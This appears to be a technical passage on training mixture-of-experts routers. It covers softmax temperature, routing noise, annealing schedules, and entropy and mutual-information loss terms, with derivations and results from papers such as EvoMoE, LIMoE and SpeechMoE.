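Balanced expert loads are therefore weak evidence of success in an upcycled model. *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Routing in Visual Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that, after 2,000 steps, expert usage looked healthy in about 26 layers of its converted image-generation model, yet the copied experts produced nearly identical outputs, with a cosine similarity above 0.99.

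The benefit of upcycling depends on the length of the training run. *OLMoE* turned a one-billion-parameter dense model, trained on 2 trillion tokens, into a mixture with eight experts. A mixture trained from scratch caught up after about 500 billion tokens and was ahead at about 600 billion. The paper that introduced upcycling used a different kind of model and routing, and found that the advantage lasted much longer, up to 120% of the dense model's training budget. Adding noise to the copied weights did not improve OLMoE's results. An upcycled model also has to keep the dense model's initialisation and architecture, and some of those design choices made training less stable.

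As a compromise, *OpenMoE* suggests training a dense model on about 20% of the tokens, copying it into experts and training the mixture on the remaining 80%. The router would then start from token vectors that already carry some context, and the experts would have more time to diverge than after a late conversion. The paper doesn't test this idea.

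## Setting the softmax temperature and the routing noise

Like the initial weights and the warm-up, the softmax temperature and the routing noise affect how quickly a router settles on the experts it selects first. For given logits, only the noise affects which experts the router selects.

Take four experts with logits 2, 1, 0 and 0:

| Temperature | First expert | Second expert | Third and fourth, each |
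|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

Top-1 routing sends this token to the first expert in all three cases, so raising T can't by itself send any token to an idle expert. In Kiselev's model, a high temperature does protect against lasting leads, which require a > 2γT, because the router draws an expert at random from the softmax probabilities. A higher T then gives the trailing expert more tokens, which doesn't happen under plain top-k selection.

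The temperature changes the layer's output. If a top-1 layer multiplies the expert's output by its probability, raising T from 0.5 to 2 halves the layer's output in this example. If a top-2 layer rescales the two weights to sum to one, the same increase changes them from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.62 and 0.38.

### How the temperature sets the speed of commitment

Write u = Wx/T for the scaled logits that enter the softmax, where W holds the router's weights and x is the token vector. The weights affect the loss only through u. If sᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to uᵢ, the gradient on expert i's row of W is sᵢx/T. A step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes that row by −ηsᵢx/T, and the scaled logit for the same token changes by

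Δuᵢ = −(η / T²) ‖x‖² sᵢ

One factor of 1/T comes from the gradient, and the other comes from dividing the new logit by T. Halving T therefore makes the scaled logits move four times as fast for the same s.

Adam rescales the gradients, which cancels the first factor, so the scaled logits move at a rate roughly proportional to 1/T. In the earlier example of a router 512 wide with a learning rate of 0.001, one step from a tie gave the favoured expert a probability of 69%. The same step gives 60% at T = 2 and 84% at T = 0.5.

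For an ordinary linear router, setting a fixed temperature has the same effect as rescaling the router's initial weights and learning rate, so tuning all three separately wastes runs. A run at temperature T routes tokens exactly like a run at T = 1 with the initial router weights divided by T and the router learning rate divided by T for Adam, or by T² for gradient descent. This assumes that weight decay shrinks the weights by the same fraction per step in both runs, and it ignores gradient clipping and Adam's small constant epsilon.

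*Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Rastegar, 2026) calculates how temperature affects the first departure from balance. The model has two experts that already differ slightly and a router that still treats them almost equally. Near balance, each step of gradient descent multiplies the router's weights along an unstable direction by 1 + ηλ/T, where λ measures how strongly the difference between the experts feeds back into the router. With ηλ = 0.01, these weights double in about 70 steps at T = 1, 35 steps at T = 0.5 and 139 steps at T = 2.

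This growth depends on 1/T rather than 1/T² because Rastegar assumes that the feedback responds to the raw router score by an amount that doesn't depend on T. If the feedback responded to the score after division by T, the growth would depend on 1/T². The calculation also treats the difference between the experts as nearly constant, so it describes only the start of specialisation. In both cases, a lower temperature makes the router settle on an expert sooner, whether or not its initial choice is a good one.

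### How a router can undo a fixed temperature

If a router's weights W are unrestricted, they can grow to offset a higher temperature T, since doubling both leaves every probability unchanged. Rastegar shows this in a small simulation with two fixed experts, where only the router learns. The router starts almost balanced and has to learn a known boundary between two regions of the input.

| Temperature | Final size of the router's weights | Size divided by temperature | Mean entropy of the routing probabilities |
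|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.43 | 28.6 | 0.046 |
| 0.10 | 2.00 | 20.0 | 0.065 |
| 0.20 | 2.78 | 13.9 | 0.093 |
| 0.40 | 3.84 | 9.6 | 0.133 |

The router found the right boundary at every temperature. Raising the temperature T eightfold made the routing only about three times softer, because the weights grew 2.7 times larger. The temperature setting may therefore be a poor guide to how sharp the routing is late in training. The spread of the scaled logits is a better measure to log.

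Weight decay makes it harder for the router to offset a higher temperature by growing its weights. To keep the same probabilities at twice the temperature, the router needs weights twice as large, and decay then removes twice as much from them at each step. If each AdamW update has size η and decay removes a fraction ηλ of the weight, where λ is the decay coefficient, the weight can't grow beyond 1/λ. Dividing by the temperature T limits the scaled weight to 1/(λT), which halves when T doubles. But at λ = 0.1 the raw weights can still reach 10, while initial weights are often around 0.02, and at a learning rate of 0.0003 the decay takes tens of thousands of steps to have much effect. Weight decay therefore can't stop the router from offsetting the temperature early in training, when many of the routing choices form.

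### Normalised scores and a learned temperature

Normalising the scores closes this escape route. Chi, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *On the Representation Collapse of Sparse Mixture of Experts*, project the token vector into a space with half as many dimensions as there are experts. The score of expert i is the cosine of the angle between the projected token and a trained vector eᵢ for that expert:

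sᵢ = (Px · eᵢ) / (‖Px‖ ‖eᵢ‖)

P is the projection matrix. Every score lies between −1 and 1, however large the weights become. This also removes one way for an expert to win many different tokens, since with ordinary dot products a longer expert vector raises the expert's score on every token where that score is positive.

At T = 1, cosine scores make the routing very soft. With 32 experts, an expert that scores 1 while all the others score 0 has a probability of only 0.08, compared with 0.47 at T = 0.3. Chi and colleagues therefore divide the scores by a temperature that they train along with the layer's other weights.

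Their balancing loss, the penalty on uneven use of experts, has a separate, fixed temperature of 0.3 for a softmax router and 0.07 for a sigmoid one. If the penalty used the learned temperature T, training could reduce the penalty by raising T until all the probabilities were nearly equal, without moving any tokens to other experts.

Even with normalisation, the length of each expert's vector eᵢ affects how quickly the router's assignments settle, because a step of a given size turns a short vector through a larger angle than a long one. Chi and colleagues found that assignments fluctuated when these vectors were short, especially with more experts, so they kept each vector at length 0.1 throughout training.

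They tested the method on a multilingual model with 32 experts and top-1 routing, trained for 125,000 steps. With a softmax router, it reached a perplexity of 18.72, compared with 19.02 for their Switch Transformer baseline, and averaged 65.3 on seven downstream tasks, compared with 63.8. After step 15,000, far fewer tokens changed experts between checkpoints than in the baseline. As with router saturation, this stability isn't necessarily a sign of good routing.

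The ablation can't show whether learning the temperature T helped, because it had no run with normalised scores and a fixed temperature. It used a sigmoid router, and accuracy on a language-inference task fell from 72.2% to 71.4% without normalisation and to 71.5% without the projection. Removing both gave 71.6%, which suggests that some of these differences are noise.

### Too cold and too hot

With a low softmax temperature T, a router quickly comes to favor one expert and is then slow to switch to another. Suppose two experts both process a token and their raw logits differ by 1, but the expert with the lower logit has become the better one. Under plain gradient descent, the gap closes at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)/T, where p is the probability of the expert with the higher logit.

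| Temperature | Leader's probability | Speed at which the gap closes (T = 1 is 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.002 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.31 |

Moderate cooling doesn't slow the correction here, but at T = 0.1 the correction is more than 400 times slower than at T = 1. Adam offsets some of this by enlarging small gradients. However, it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so tokens with settled routing still contribute little compared with undecided ones. If the router never selects the trailing expert, changing the temperature won't close the gap.

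Lowering the temperature T during training can also turn a small disadvantage into a large one. Halving T squares the odds between two experts, so an expert with a probability of 0.01 drops to 0.0001. In the two-expert equation of Xu and colleagues, an expert with a constant advantage of 1 takes 42 time units to recover from 0.01 to 0.05. At half the temperature, recovering from 0.0001 to 0.05 takes about 1,220 time units, even though the scaled logits respond four times as fast.

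Lowering the temperature slows recovery much less with Adam. Xu and colleagues also derive that, for any optimiser, an expert reaches a given probability exactly when its gains in log-odds add up to the gap between its starting log-odds and the log-odds of that probability. Halving the temperature widens this gap from 1.65 to 6.25, but Adam's log-odds gains are also about twice as fast as at the original temperature. If every update pushed in the right direction at full size, recovery would take roughly 1.9 times as many steps as before the temperature was halved, rather than 29 times.

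If the softmax temperature is too high and the layer runs every expert, the experts get nearly equal probabilities and can stay too similar, as in a dense phase. Top-k selection weakens this effect.

The problem may not appear until the router sharpens. Experts that were trained to contribute to an average then have to produce a good output alone, and the layer's output can shrink suddenly, as it can at the end of a dense phase.

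### Annealing from high to low

Annealing tries to avoid both problems by starting at a high temperature and lowering it gradually. Miao, Cao and colleagues (2021) built a dense-to-sparse gate on this idea in *EvoMoE*. Their motivation was an ordinary top-1 model in which most tokens first went to the same expert out of 16, and the others caught up only after hundreds of steps.

Training has two phases. At first the layer has a single expert, which processes every token. The researchers then copy it into several experts and set a different random part of each copy's weights to zero, so that the copies differ. From then on, the gate works as follows:

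1. It adds random noise to the logits, divides them by T and applies a softmax.
2. Every expert with a probability above 0.001 processes the token.
3. T falls from 2.0 to 0.3, so fewer experts pass the threshold.
4. After the annealing period, the gate switches to top-1 routing.

Here the temperature does affect which experts run, because the gate compares probabilities with a fixed threshold instead of ranking them. An expert drops out when its score is about 6.9T below a dominant expert's, a gap of 13.8 at T = 2.0 but 2.1 at T = 0.3. With logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0 and no noise, all four experts still pass at T = 0.3. But the first expert has 96% of the weight by then, so switching to top-1 changes the output far less than it would at T = 2.

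In a language model trained for 200,000 steps, the single-expert phase took 10,000 steps and the annealing took the next 5,000. Even if all 16 experts had run throughout the annealing, the total expert computation would have risen by about 38%. The table gives the test perplexity of models with the same computation per token at inference.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Dense model of matching cost | 14.92 |
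| Switch Transformer | 13.12 |
| Fixed assignment by hashing | 12.87 |
| Balanced assignment (BASE layers) | 12.45 |
| EvoMoE | 12.24 |

A separate run used the annealed gate without the single-expert phase. It reached the same validation perplexity as the Switch Transformer in half the steps and with about 30% less computation.

The annealed gate accounts for most of the gain. On English-to-German translation, Miao and colleagues report a BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference translations) of 29.6 for the full method. The score stayed at 29.6 without the single-expert phase but fell to 28.7 without the annealed gate, close to the Switch Transformer's 28.4. When the temperature fell over 15,000 steps, the exact schedule mattered little, except at extremes such as a start at 1.0 or an end at 0.1.

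This is good evidence for starting dense, but weaker evidence for annealing the temperature. The ablation replaced the whole gate, which changed the temperature, the noise and the number of active experts at once. The gain could come just from every expert seeing many tokens early on. A top-k model that anneals T without running more experts gets none of that benefit, because annealing only makes the router learn more slowly at first and faster later.

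### When soft routing is close enough to hard

Anyone designing an annealing schedule also has to decide when it is safe to stop. Rastegar studies the limit in which a softmax mixture becomes hard top-1 routing, and finds that agreement between the two depends on how many inputs lie close to a tie, so a low temperature alone is not enough.

Let Δ be the gap between the two highest logits for an input. With N experts and temperature T, the experts other than the leader have a total weight of at most (N − 1) exp(−Δ/T). For 16 experts and a gap of 5T, that is at most about 10%, so replacing the mixture with its leader changes the output little. When the gap is about the size of T, the top two experts have comparable weights, and using only the leader can change the output substantially. Rastegar proves that if the outputs are bounded and few inputs lie near a tie, the difference between the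 soft and hard losses shrinks at least in proportion to T.

In a simulation with two experts and a known boundary, the share of inputs with a gap of at most 2T was 3.2% at T = 0.02, 31% at T = 0.2 and 77% at T = 0.6. The difference in loss between soft and hard routing at these temperatures was 0.012, 0.120 and 0.339. Rastegar then held T at 0.1 and moved the boundary from the densest part of the data to a sparse region. The share of inputs near the boundary fell from 15.9% to 1.3%, and the difference in loss fell from 0.061 to 0.005. The share of inputs reassigned by a small fixed change to the router fell from 2.5% to 0.2%.

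This suggests counting the tokens whose two highest logits are less than 2T apart before switching to top-1 routing. At a gap of 2T, the second expert still has 12% of the pair's combined weight. If many tokens have a smaller gap, more cooling or more training should reduce the change in loss at the switch. For a switch to top-k, the corresponding gap is between the logits of the experts ranked k and k + 1. The theory compares the losses before and after the switch for the same weights, so it doesn't cover further training.

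### Noise that changes the selection

Random noise added to the logits gives experts that would not otherwise be selected a chance to process tokens. An expert selected this way receives a gradient, and the router learns something about its usefulness. How often this happens depends on the size of the noise relative to the gaps between the logits. The table shows how often each of four experts ranks first when their logits before noise are 2, 1, 0 and 0.

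| Noise added to each logit | First expert | Second expert | Third and fourth, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.69 | 83% | 15% | 1% |
| Standard Gumbel | 61% | 22% | 8% |
| Standard Gumbel, after the logits have doubled | 85% | 12% | 2% |

Gumbel noise is −log(−log U), where U is a random number between 0 and 1. With this noise, the probability that an expert has the highest noisy logit equals its softmax probability at T = 1, so the third row matches the table at the start of this section. With top-2 selection, the third expert would process this token 24% of the time. The last row shows that noise of a fixed size has less effect if the router's logits grow, as does a fixed temperature.

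Gumbel-softmax sampling adds Gumbel noise to the logits, divides by T and applies the softmax. As T falls, the result approaches a random choice of a single expert, but it stays smooth enough for gradients to pass through. The dense-to-sparse gate of Miao and colleagues uses this formula. Because the gate adds the noise before dividing by T, lowering T doesn't change the order of the noisy logits, so the choice of top expert is just as random at T = 0.3 as at T = 2.0 if the original logits haven't changed. For the randomness to fade during annealing, the noise has to shrink too. Multiplying the noise by T does this, and the router then picks each expert with its softmax probability at the current temperature.

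In the noisy top-k gating of Shazeer and colleagues, the router learns how much noise to add:

H(x)ᵢ = (x · W_g)ᵢ + εᵢ · softplus((x · W_noise)ᵢ)

W_g holds the ordinary router weights, and εᵢ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. A second weight matrix, W_noise, sets a separate noise level for each pair of token and expert, and softplus(a) = log(1 + eᵃ) keeps that level positive. W_noise starts at zero, so the noise initially has a standard deviation of log 2, or 0.69, as in the second row of the table. The router keeps the k highest values of H and applies the softmax to them.

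The softmax uses the noisy values, so an expert that enters the top k because of the noise also gets a substantial weight. The expert then learns more from the token than it would if the noise affected only the selection, but it disturbs the output more if it performs poorly.

The noise also allows a differentiable estimate of each expert's load. A count of tokens has no useful gradient, but the probability that an expert is selected does. For an expert whose noise-free logit is 0.5 below the cut-off, with a noise level of 0.69, that probability is about 24%, and it rises smoothly with the logit. Shazeer and colleagues add up these probabilities over the batch to estimate each expert's load, and use the estimate in one of their balancing losses. Experts that narrowly miss the cut-off therefore get a gradient from that loss even when they process no tokens.

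Input jitter is a milder option. It multiplies each entry of the router's input by a random factor close to 1, for example between 0.99 and 1.01. With random router weights, the resulting noise in a logit is only about 0.6% of the logit's typical size, so jitter reorders only experts that are almost tied and doesn't help one that trails by a wide margin. The noise grows in proportion to the router's weights, so it stays the same size relative to the logits as the weights grow. But if the weights start at zero, jitter adds no noise to the logits and can't break the initial tie.

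More exploration can also hurt quality. Fedus and colleagues found that input jitter did slightly better than no randomness, while sampling the expert from the softmax probabilities did clearly worse. In the four-expert example, sampling sends 39% of tokens to an expert other than the router's first choice.

Noise does not reliably prevent collapse. Shazeer and colleagues compared two balancing losses in 256-expert models that all used noisy top-k gating. In the run with neither loss, the busiest expert had 17.8 times the average load, and test perplexity was 39.8, compared with 35.6 or 35.7 in the runs with at least one loss. Training could shrink the noise in that run, so a fixed amount might have done better. But fixed noise helps less as an expert's lead grows. With standard Gumbel noise, an expert whose logit is 5 below the leader's comes first for fewer than 1% of tokens.

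## Adding an entropy term to the loss

An entropy term in the training loss rewards or penalizes spreading probability evenly over the experts. Unlike temperature and noise, it doesn't change how the router turns its logits into a choice. Some recipes compute the entropy for each token and others for the whole batch, and the two versions can have opposite effects.

### Per-token entropy, batch entropy and their difference

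Let H denote entropy, pₙ the routing probabilities for token n, and p̄ their average over the B tokens of a batch. Per-token entropy is the mean of H(pₙ) over the tokens, and batch entropy is H(p̄). The table compares them for two experts and four tokens (ln 2 is about 0.69).

| Routing | First expert's probability on the four tokens | Per-token entropy | Batch entropy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
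| Collapse | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | ln 2 | ln 2 | 0 |
| Clean specialisation | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | ln 2 | ln 2 |
| Partial specialisation | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.33 | ln 2 | 0.37 |

Clean specialisation looks the same as collapse if you measure only per-token entropy, and the same as uniform routing if you measure only batch entropy. Subtracting the average per-token entropy from the batch entropy distinguishes it from both. The difference is the mutual information between token and expert, which measures how much knowing the token reduces uncertainty about the expert. Mutual information is never negative, so if a training log shows batch entropy below average per-token entropy, the code is probably computing the two from different tokens.

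High mutual information doesn't mean that the tokens are divided well. A fixed random table that sends half the tokens to each expert also scores ln 2.

*Modular Networks* (Kirsch, Kunze and Barber, 2018) used both entropies to monitor training but did not add an entropy term to the loss. In its simplest test, the inputs came from two groups, and the correct output was a rotation of the input in one group and a rescaling in the other. With two modules (the paper's word for experts), per-token entropy fell to zero and batch entropy settled near ln 2, as in the third row. The method keeps the best module found so far for each example and makes many gradient updates before reconsidering the assignments. Clean specialisation can therefore emerge from the task alone, if the modules have time to become different during training.

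### What each term encourages

A per-token entropy bonus pushes each token's routing probabilities towards uniform. This counteracts an expert's early lead, but it also works against specialisation. In a top-k layer, the bonus may not change which experts receive a token, because the experts' ranking can stay the same.

Penalising the entropy of each token's routing distribution makes the router's choices more decisive. Used alone, the penalty is dangerous early in training, because it shifts more probability to the experts the router already scores highest, and it can be just as low when routing collapses as when experts specialise.

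Rewarding batch entropy counteracts collapse while still letting the router strongly prefer one expert for each token. But batch entropy is also highest when the router gives every expert equal probability for every token. Many recipes therefore also penalise per-token entropy. With equal weights on the two terms, this amounts to maximising the mutual information between tokens and experts.

### Why an entropy bonus fades when an expert needs it most

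Suppose the loss contains the term −αH(p) for a single token, where α is the weight of the bonus. The derivative of H with respect to pᵢ is −(log pᵢ + 1). Multiplying by the softmax Jacobian at T = 1 gives

∂H/∂zⱼ = −pⱼ (log pⱼ + H)

Gradient descent moves logit j in proportion to α times this expression. The probability-weighted average of log p is −H, so the bonus raises the logit of every expert whose log-probability is below that average. But this change also contains the factor pⱼ, which shrinks much faster than log pⱼ grows in magnitude.

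An alternative is to penalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution u to p:

D(u‖p) = Σ (1/N) log((1/N) / pᵢ)

The divergence D(u‖p), where u is the uniform distribution over the N experts and p is the router's distribution, has gradient pⱼ − 1/N on logit j. Minimising it by gradient descent therefore raises the logit of a neglected expert at a rate close to 1/N, however small the expert's probability. The order of the two distributions matters, because the reverse divergence, D(p‖u), equals log N − H(p). Penalising that has the same gradient as the entropy bonus.

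For the four experts with logits 2, 1, 0 and −1, the entropy bonus pushes the third logit up by 0.13 and the fourth by only 0.08, although the fourth expert is further behind. The divergence penalty pushes the third logit up by 0.16 and the fourth by 0.22.

The next table shows how the entropy term affects the weaker of two experts when no other gradient acts on the router. The times are for plain gradient descent with a weight of 1 on the entropy term, in the same units as the earlier recovery times. A weight of 0.01 makes them 100 times longer.

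| Weaker expert's probability | Push from entropy bonus | Push from divergence penalty | Time to reach 0.05 with bonus | Time to reach 0.05 with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.045 | 0.49 | 10.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.0069 | 0.499 | 85 | 4.1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.5 | 619 | 6.4 |

An entropy bonus is better at preventing lock-in than at reversing it. Under plain gradient descent, a bonus with coefficient α shrinks the log-odds between two experts at a relative rate of α/2 when the split is nearly even. This rate is about 25 times lower once the weaker expert's probability has fallen to 0.01, so recovery is slow. Adam would shorten it.

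Both terms need a softmax over all the experts. If it covers only the selected experts, neither term affects the others. Even with a full softmax, the terms change only how the router scores the experts, not an idle expert's own weights.

### How large a lead each term allows

The same formulas show where the router settles if one expert is steadily better. Treat gᵢ, the rate at which the loss rises with expert i's weight, as constant. Minimising Σ pᵢgᵢ − αH(p) gives

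pᵢ ∝ exp(−gᵢ / α)

For two experts whose g's differ by Δ, the log-odds settle at Δ/α. If Δ is 0.1, the weaker expert's probability is 12% at α = 0.05 but only 0.005% at α = 0.01. Reducing the entropy weight α fivefold can therefore remove a useful floor on that probability.

The divergence penalty is less sensitive to α. When its push equals the task's, the weaker expert gets 19% at α = 0.05 and still about 5% at α = 0.01.

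This protection has a price. When the penalty applies to each token, it also pushes up experts that the router has good reason to avoid for that token. In a well-specialised layer of eight experts, seven logits get a push of nearly 1/8 on every token. Applying the penalty to the batch average avoids much of this. The gradient on the logit of expert j for token n is then

(1/BN) · (pₙⱼ Σᵢ pₙᵢ/p̄ᵢ − pₙⱼ/p̄ⱼ)

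The last term contains the ratio of the expert's probability on this token to its average probability. That ratio can be near or above 1 even when both probabilities are tiny, so the total push doesn't fade, and it is strongest on the tokens where the expert's probability is already highest. The gradient of batch entropy is proportional to pₙⱼ and lacks this ratio, so it fades like the per-token bonus.

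### Mutual information cannot break a complete tie

Subtracting the gradient of per-token entropy from that of batch entropy gives the gradient of mutual information:

(1/B) · pₙⱼ (log(pₙⱼ/p̄ⱼ) − D(pₙ‖p̄))

Maximising mutual information raises an expert's logit on tokens where the expert's probability is well above its average across tokens, and lowers the logit on other tokens. This amplifies differences in how the router treats tokens.

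If the router gives every token the same probabilities, pₙ equals p̄ and the gradient is zero, whether the routing is uniform or collapsed. Suppose two experts have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 on every token. The reward for batch entropy pushes the weaker expert's logit up with a gradient of magnitude 0.045, and the penalty on per-token entropy pushes it down equally. The router can escape this collapsed state only if the batch term has a larger weight than the per-token term, or if something else first makes the router distinguish between tokens.

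### LIMoE: both terms on images and text

In *Multimodal Contrastive Learning with LIMoE* (2022), Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues tested both terms in a model that processes images and text with the same experts. The model learned to match images with their captions, and its batches contained 3 to 17 times as many image tokens as text tokens.

The usual balancing losses allowed the router to send all the text tokens to one expert while spreading the image tokens over many. That expert then overflowed and dropped most of the text tokens. In the standard setup, the router could drop every text token and still bring the loss that penalizes uneven importance to within 0.5% of its minimum.

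Mustafa and colleagues therefore computed both entropies separately for images and text. They call the penalty on per-token entropy the local loss and the reward for batch entropy the global loss. Adding them for text one at a time had these effects:

1. With only the usual balancing losses, some experts specialised in text, but the router often changed its preferences and dropped many text tokens.
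2. The local loss made the router's choices decisive, but all text tokens then went to the same expert, and even more of them were dropped.
3. With the global loss as well, text used several experts, the assignments were stable and few text tokens were lost.

The second step shows the danger of penalising per-token entropy alone. In the third step, the global loss was max(0, τ − H(p̄)), so increasing the batch entropy H(p̄) no longer reduced the loss once it reached τ. Setting τ = log S therefore encourages a spread of tokens equivalent to using at least S experts evenly. The number of text experts closely followed S, and accuracy changed little with S unless S was too low.

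To find out which losses mattered, the researchers trained models with more than 100 combinations of losses. Each model had 32 experts and top-1 routing, and trained for 100,000 steps. For each entropy loss, the table shows the best accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, among runs that used the loss and among runs that didn't. The models had no extra training on ImageNet's categories.

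| Loss | Best accuracy with it | Best accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Local, text | 56.2% | 53.3% |
| Global, text | 56.2% | 54.3% |
| Local, images | 53.5% | 56.2% |
| Global, images | 56.2% | 56.0% |

The same local loss helped for text but hurt for images. The global loss made little difference for images because their batch entropy was already so high that the reward was usually switched off. These figures compare the best runs of two groups, not matched pairs, so the smallest difference means little.

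The imbalance between the number of image and text tokens doesn't explain the whole benefit of the entropy losses. When larger patches reduced each image to 16 tokens, the same number as the text, accuracy was 40.7% with the entropy losses and 26.8% with the usual ones. With 196 tokens per image, the figures were 57.2% and 17.5%.

The local loss may have helped partly by protecting text tokens from being dropped. When an expert is full, LIMoE drops the tokens with the lowest routing weights first, and the local loss raises the routing weights of text tokens. Dropping tokens at random instead reduced accuracy from 56.8% to 37.6%. A model without a capacity limit would not benefit from this protection.

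### Mutual information with tasks and datasets

Mutual information can also link experts to labelled groups of inputs. In *Mod-Squad*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022) trained one vision model on 13 tasks, with a separate router for each task and a shared pool of experts in each layer. Their loss averages the routing probabilities over each task's inputs and maximises the mutual information between task and expert.

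This objective ignores how the router divides the inputs within a task. Suppose two tasks each use a different pair of four experts. The objective is ln 2 whether each token goes to one expert in its pair or is weighted equally between both. The mutual information between token and expert would be ln 4 in the first case and ln 2 in the second.

With the added loss term weighted at 0.001 per layer, Mod-Squad did 5.6% better on average than separate models for each task. M³ViT, an earlier mixture model, did 3.3% better, but it had fewer parameters. A version of Mod-Squad the same size as M³ViT, with experts only in the feed-forward layers, did 3.9% better than the separate models.

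There is better evidence that the mutual-information loss concentrates each task on a few experts. When the researchers kept only the 40% of experts that a task used most, the average gain was 5.5%. A control model with the same architecture and a standard balancing loss got much worse when they removed experts. They used this control only to compare pruning and expert use, so it doesn't show how much of the accuracy gain came from the mutual-information loss.

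*An Efficient General-Purpose Modular Vision Model via Multi-Task Heterogeneous Training* (2023) applies the same loss to datasets instead of tasks, so that a new dataset uses only a small set of experts. Mustafa and colleagues tried the equivalent for images and text, replacing all four entropy losses with the mutual information between modality and expert. This needed no thresholds, but accuracy on ImageNet was 1.5% lower without extra training and 0.1% lower with ten examples per class.

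The gradient-aligned routing of Li and colleagues (2026) achieves specialisation without an entropy term. It rewards the router for grouping training examples whose gradients point in similar directions. Their general formula includes a per-token entropy bonus, which makes the probabilities proportional to exp(score / weight), as in the derivation above, but they set the bonus's weight to zero. On five mixtures of text-classification tasks, accuracy was still about 1.1 percentage points higher than with the task loss alone, both when they trained the whole model and when they froze most of it. Loads were also more even in the mostly frozen models.

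### Routers trained by reinforcement learning

Some routers that make a hard choice learn from a reward, and an entropy bonus adds αH(p) to it. If the router samples its choice from p, the bonus immediately sends more inputs to neglected experts, even if their ranking stays the same.

The first reward for expert use in this line of work encouraged the router to concentrate on a few experts. In *Routing Networks*, Rosenbaum, Klinger and Riemer (2017) gave the router +1 for a correct classification and −1 for a wrong one. They added a bonus proportional to the average probability with which the router had chosen the same module in the past, hoping to discard unused modules after training. The best results generally came with a small bonus or none.

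Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues (2019), in *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation*, also tested negative values of the weight α, which reduced the router's reward for choosing a popular module. This resembles a reward for batch entropy, although it isn't an entropy bonus. If module a receives a share fₐ of the choices, the average extra reward is proportional to α Σ fₐ², which for negative α is highest when all shares are equal.

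On image classification, the diversity reward had no visible effect. On a language-inference task, negative weights on the reward made the model learn much faster, but the entropy of the router's choices didn't change, so more varied choices can't explain the faster learning. The researchers suggest that the language task was more prone to interference between examples, but say a full interpretation is very difficult. They describe most of their results as qualitative and did no extensive search for good settings. They propose letting the diversity reward fall to zero once training is stable, but leave that to future work.

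The learning algorithm had a clearer effect on collapse. In image-classification runs with a separate router for each layer and no task labels, most policy-gradient methods, which adjust the choice probabilities directly, ended up using a single path. Q-learning and advantage learning, which estimate the value of each choice, kept using several modules. Even these runs ended about 30% below models whose routers received task labels, so using several modules did not ensure good routing.

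### When routing drifts towards uniform

Routing can also be too even. *SpeechMoE* (You, Feng and colleagues, 2021) trained speech-recognition models with top-1 routing on 10,000 hours of Mandarin. With only the balancing loss of Fedus and colleagues, which combines token counts with average probabilities, the router's probabilities tended towards uniform and the model performed badly. This corresponds to the second row of the first table, where balance is perfect but the router has learned nothing about the tokens.

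One penalty makes the router's choice of expert for each token more decisive. It rescales the token's probabilities so that their squares sum to one, then adds up the rescaled values. With four experts, the total is 1 if one expert has all the probability and 2 if all four have equal shares. The penalty is therefore lowest and highest at the same points as per-token entropy.

Later, they replaced the balancing loss with N Σ p̄ᵢ², which is 1 when the average probabilities are even and N when routing collapses to one expert. This term serves the same purpose as a reward for batch entropy. Both terms had a weight of 0.1. The table shows the percentage of characters that each four-expert model got wrong. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

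| Model | Read speech | Conversation | Spontaneous speech | AISHELL-2 (public test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing loss only | 1.81 | 22.49 | 24.90 | 4.50 |
| With the penalty on even probabilities | 1.69 | 22.47 | 24.70 | 4.25 |
| With extra input to the routers | 1.63 | 22.15 | 24.15 | 4.16 |
| With the new batch term instead of the balancing loss | 1.58 | 21.57 | 23.31 | 4.00 |

The penalty improved results on all four tests, but barely on conversation. The new batch term brought larger gains on conversation and spontaneous speech. You et al. don't report the entropies, so the table doesn't show how much more concentrated the router's probabilities became.

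A balancing loss can also fail to prevent routing collapse. *Robust Experts* (Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared the loss of Fedus and colleagues with a reward for batch entropy in image classifiers, and routing collapsed despite the balancing loss in a layer with eight experts. In models with four experts, the entropy reward led to higher accuracy on deliberately altered images in nearly all configurations, especially when training included such images. However, among models trained on altered images with the entropy reward, accuracy on ordinary images fell steadily as the number of experts increased. The position and number of the mixture layers mattered more than the choice of loss.

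They also tested a divergence penalty, which did better than the entropy reward in normal training and worse in training on altered images. But the penalty was D(p̄‖u), which, as they show, differs from negative batch entropy only by a constant. The two losses have identical gradients at the same weight, so any difference in results must come from the weights, the implementation or chance. This is a reason to read small differences in their results cautiously. The comparison also does not test D(u‖p), whose advantage over an entropy bonus is supported only by the derivation.

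### Choosing the weight and schedule

Published loss weights are only a rough guide. Mod-Squad uses 0.001 in each layer and SpeechMoE uses 0.1. LIMoE multiplies the average of all its auxiliary losses by 0.04, so each loss has an effective weight below 0.04. The three models' task losses also differ in scale.

A better starting point for choosing the entropy weight is Δ, the difference in usefulness between experts. With two experts, keeping the weaker one at 5% takes a weight of about Δ/3, because the log-odds of a 95:5 split are 2.9. In a top-2 layer, backpropagation gives g for both selected experts, so their typical difference is easy to record. Both g's change during training, so this weight is an estimate that will need adjusting.

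The gradients also suggest when to use each term. A reward for batch entropy is most useful from the first step, while probabilities are still large enough for it to work. A penalty on per-token entropy is safer once the router treats different tokens differently, because before that it mainly strengthens whichever expert is already ahead. Any bonus for per-token entropy should fade after the first phase, or it will keep working against specialisation. LIMoE's threshold schedules the batch term automatically, since the reward stops when batch entropy is high enough and returns if it drops.

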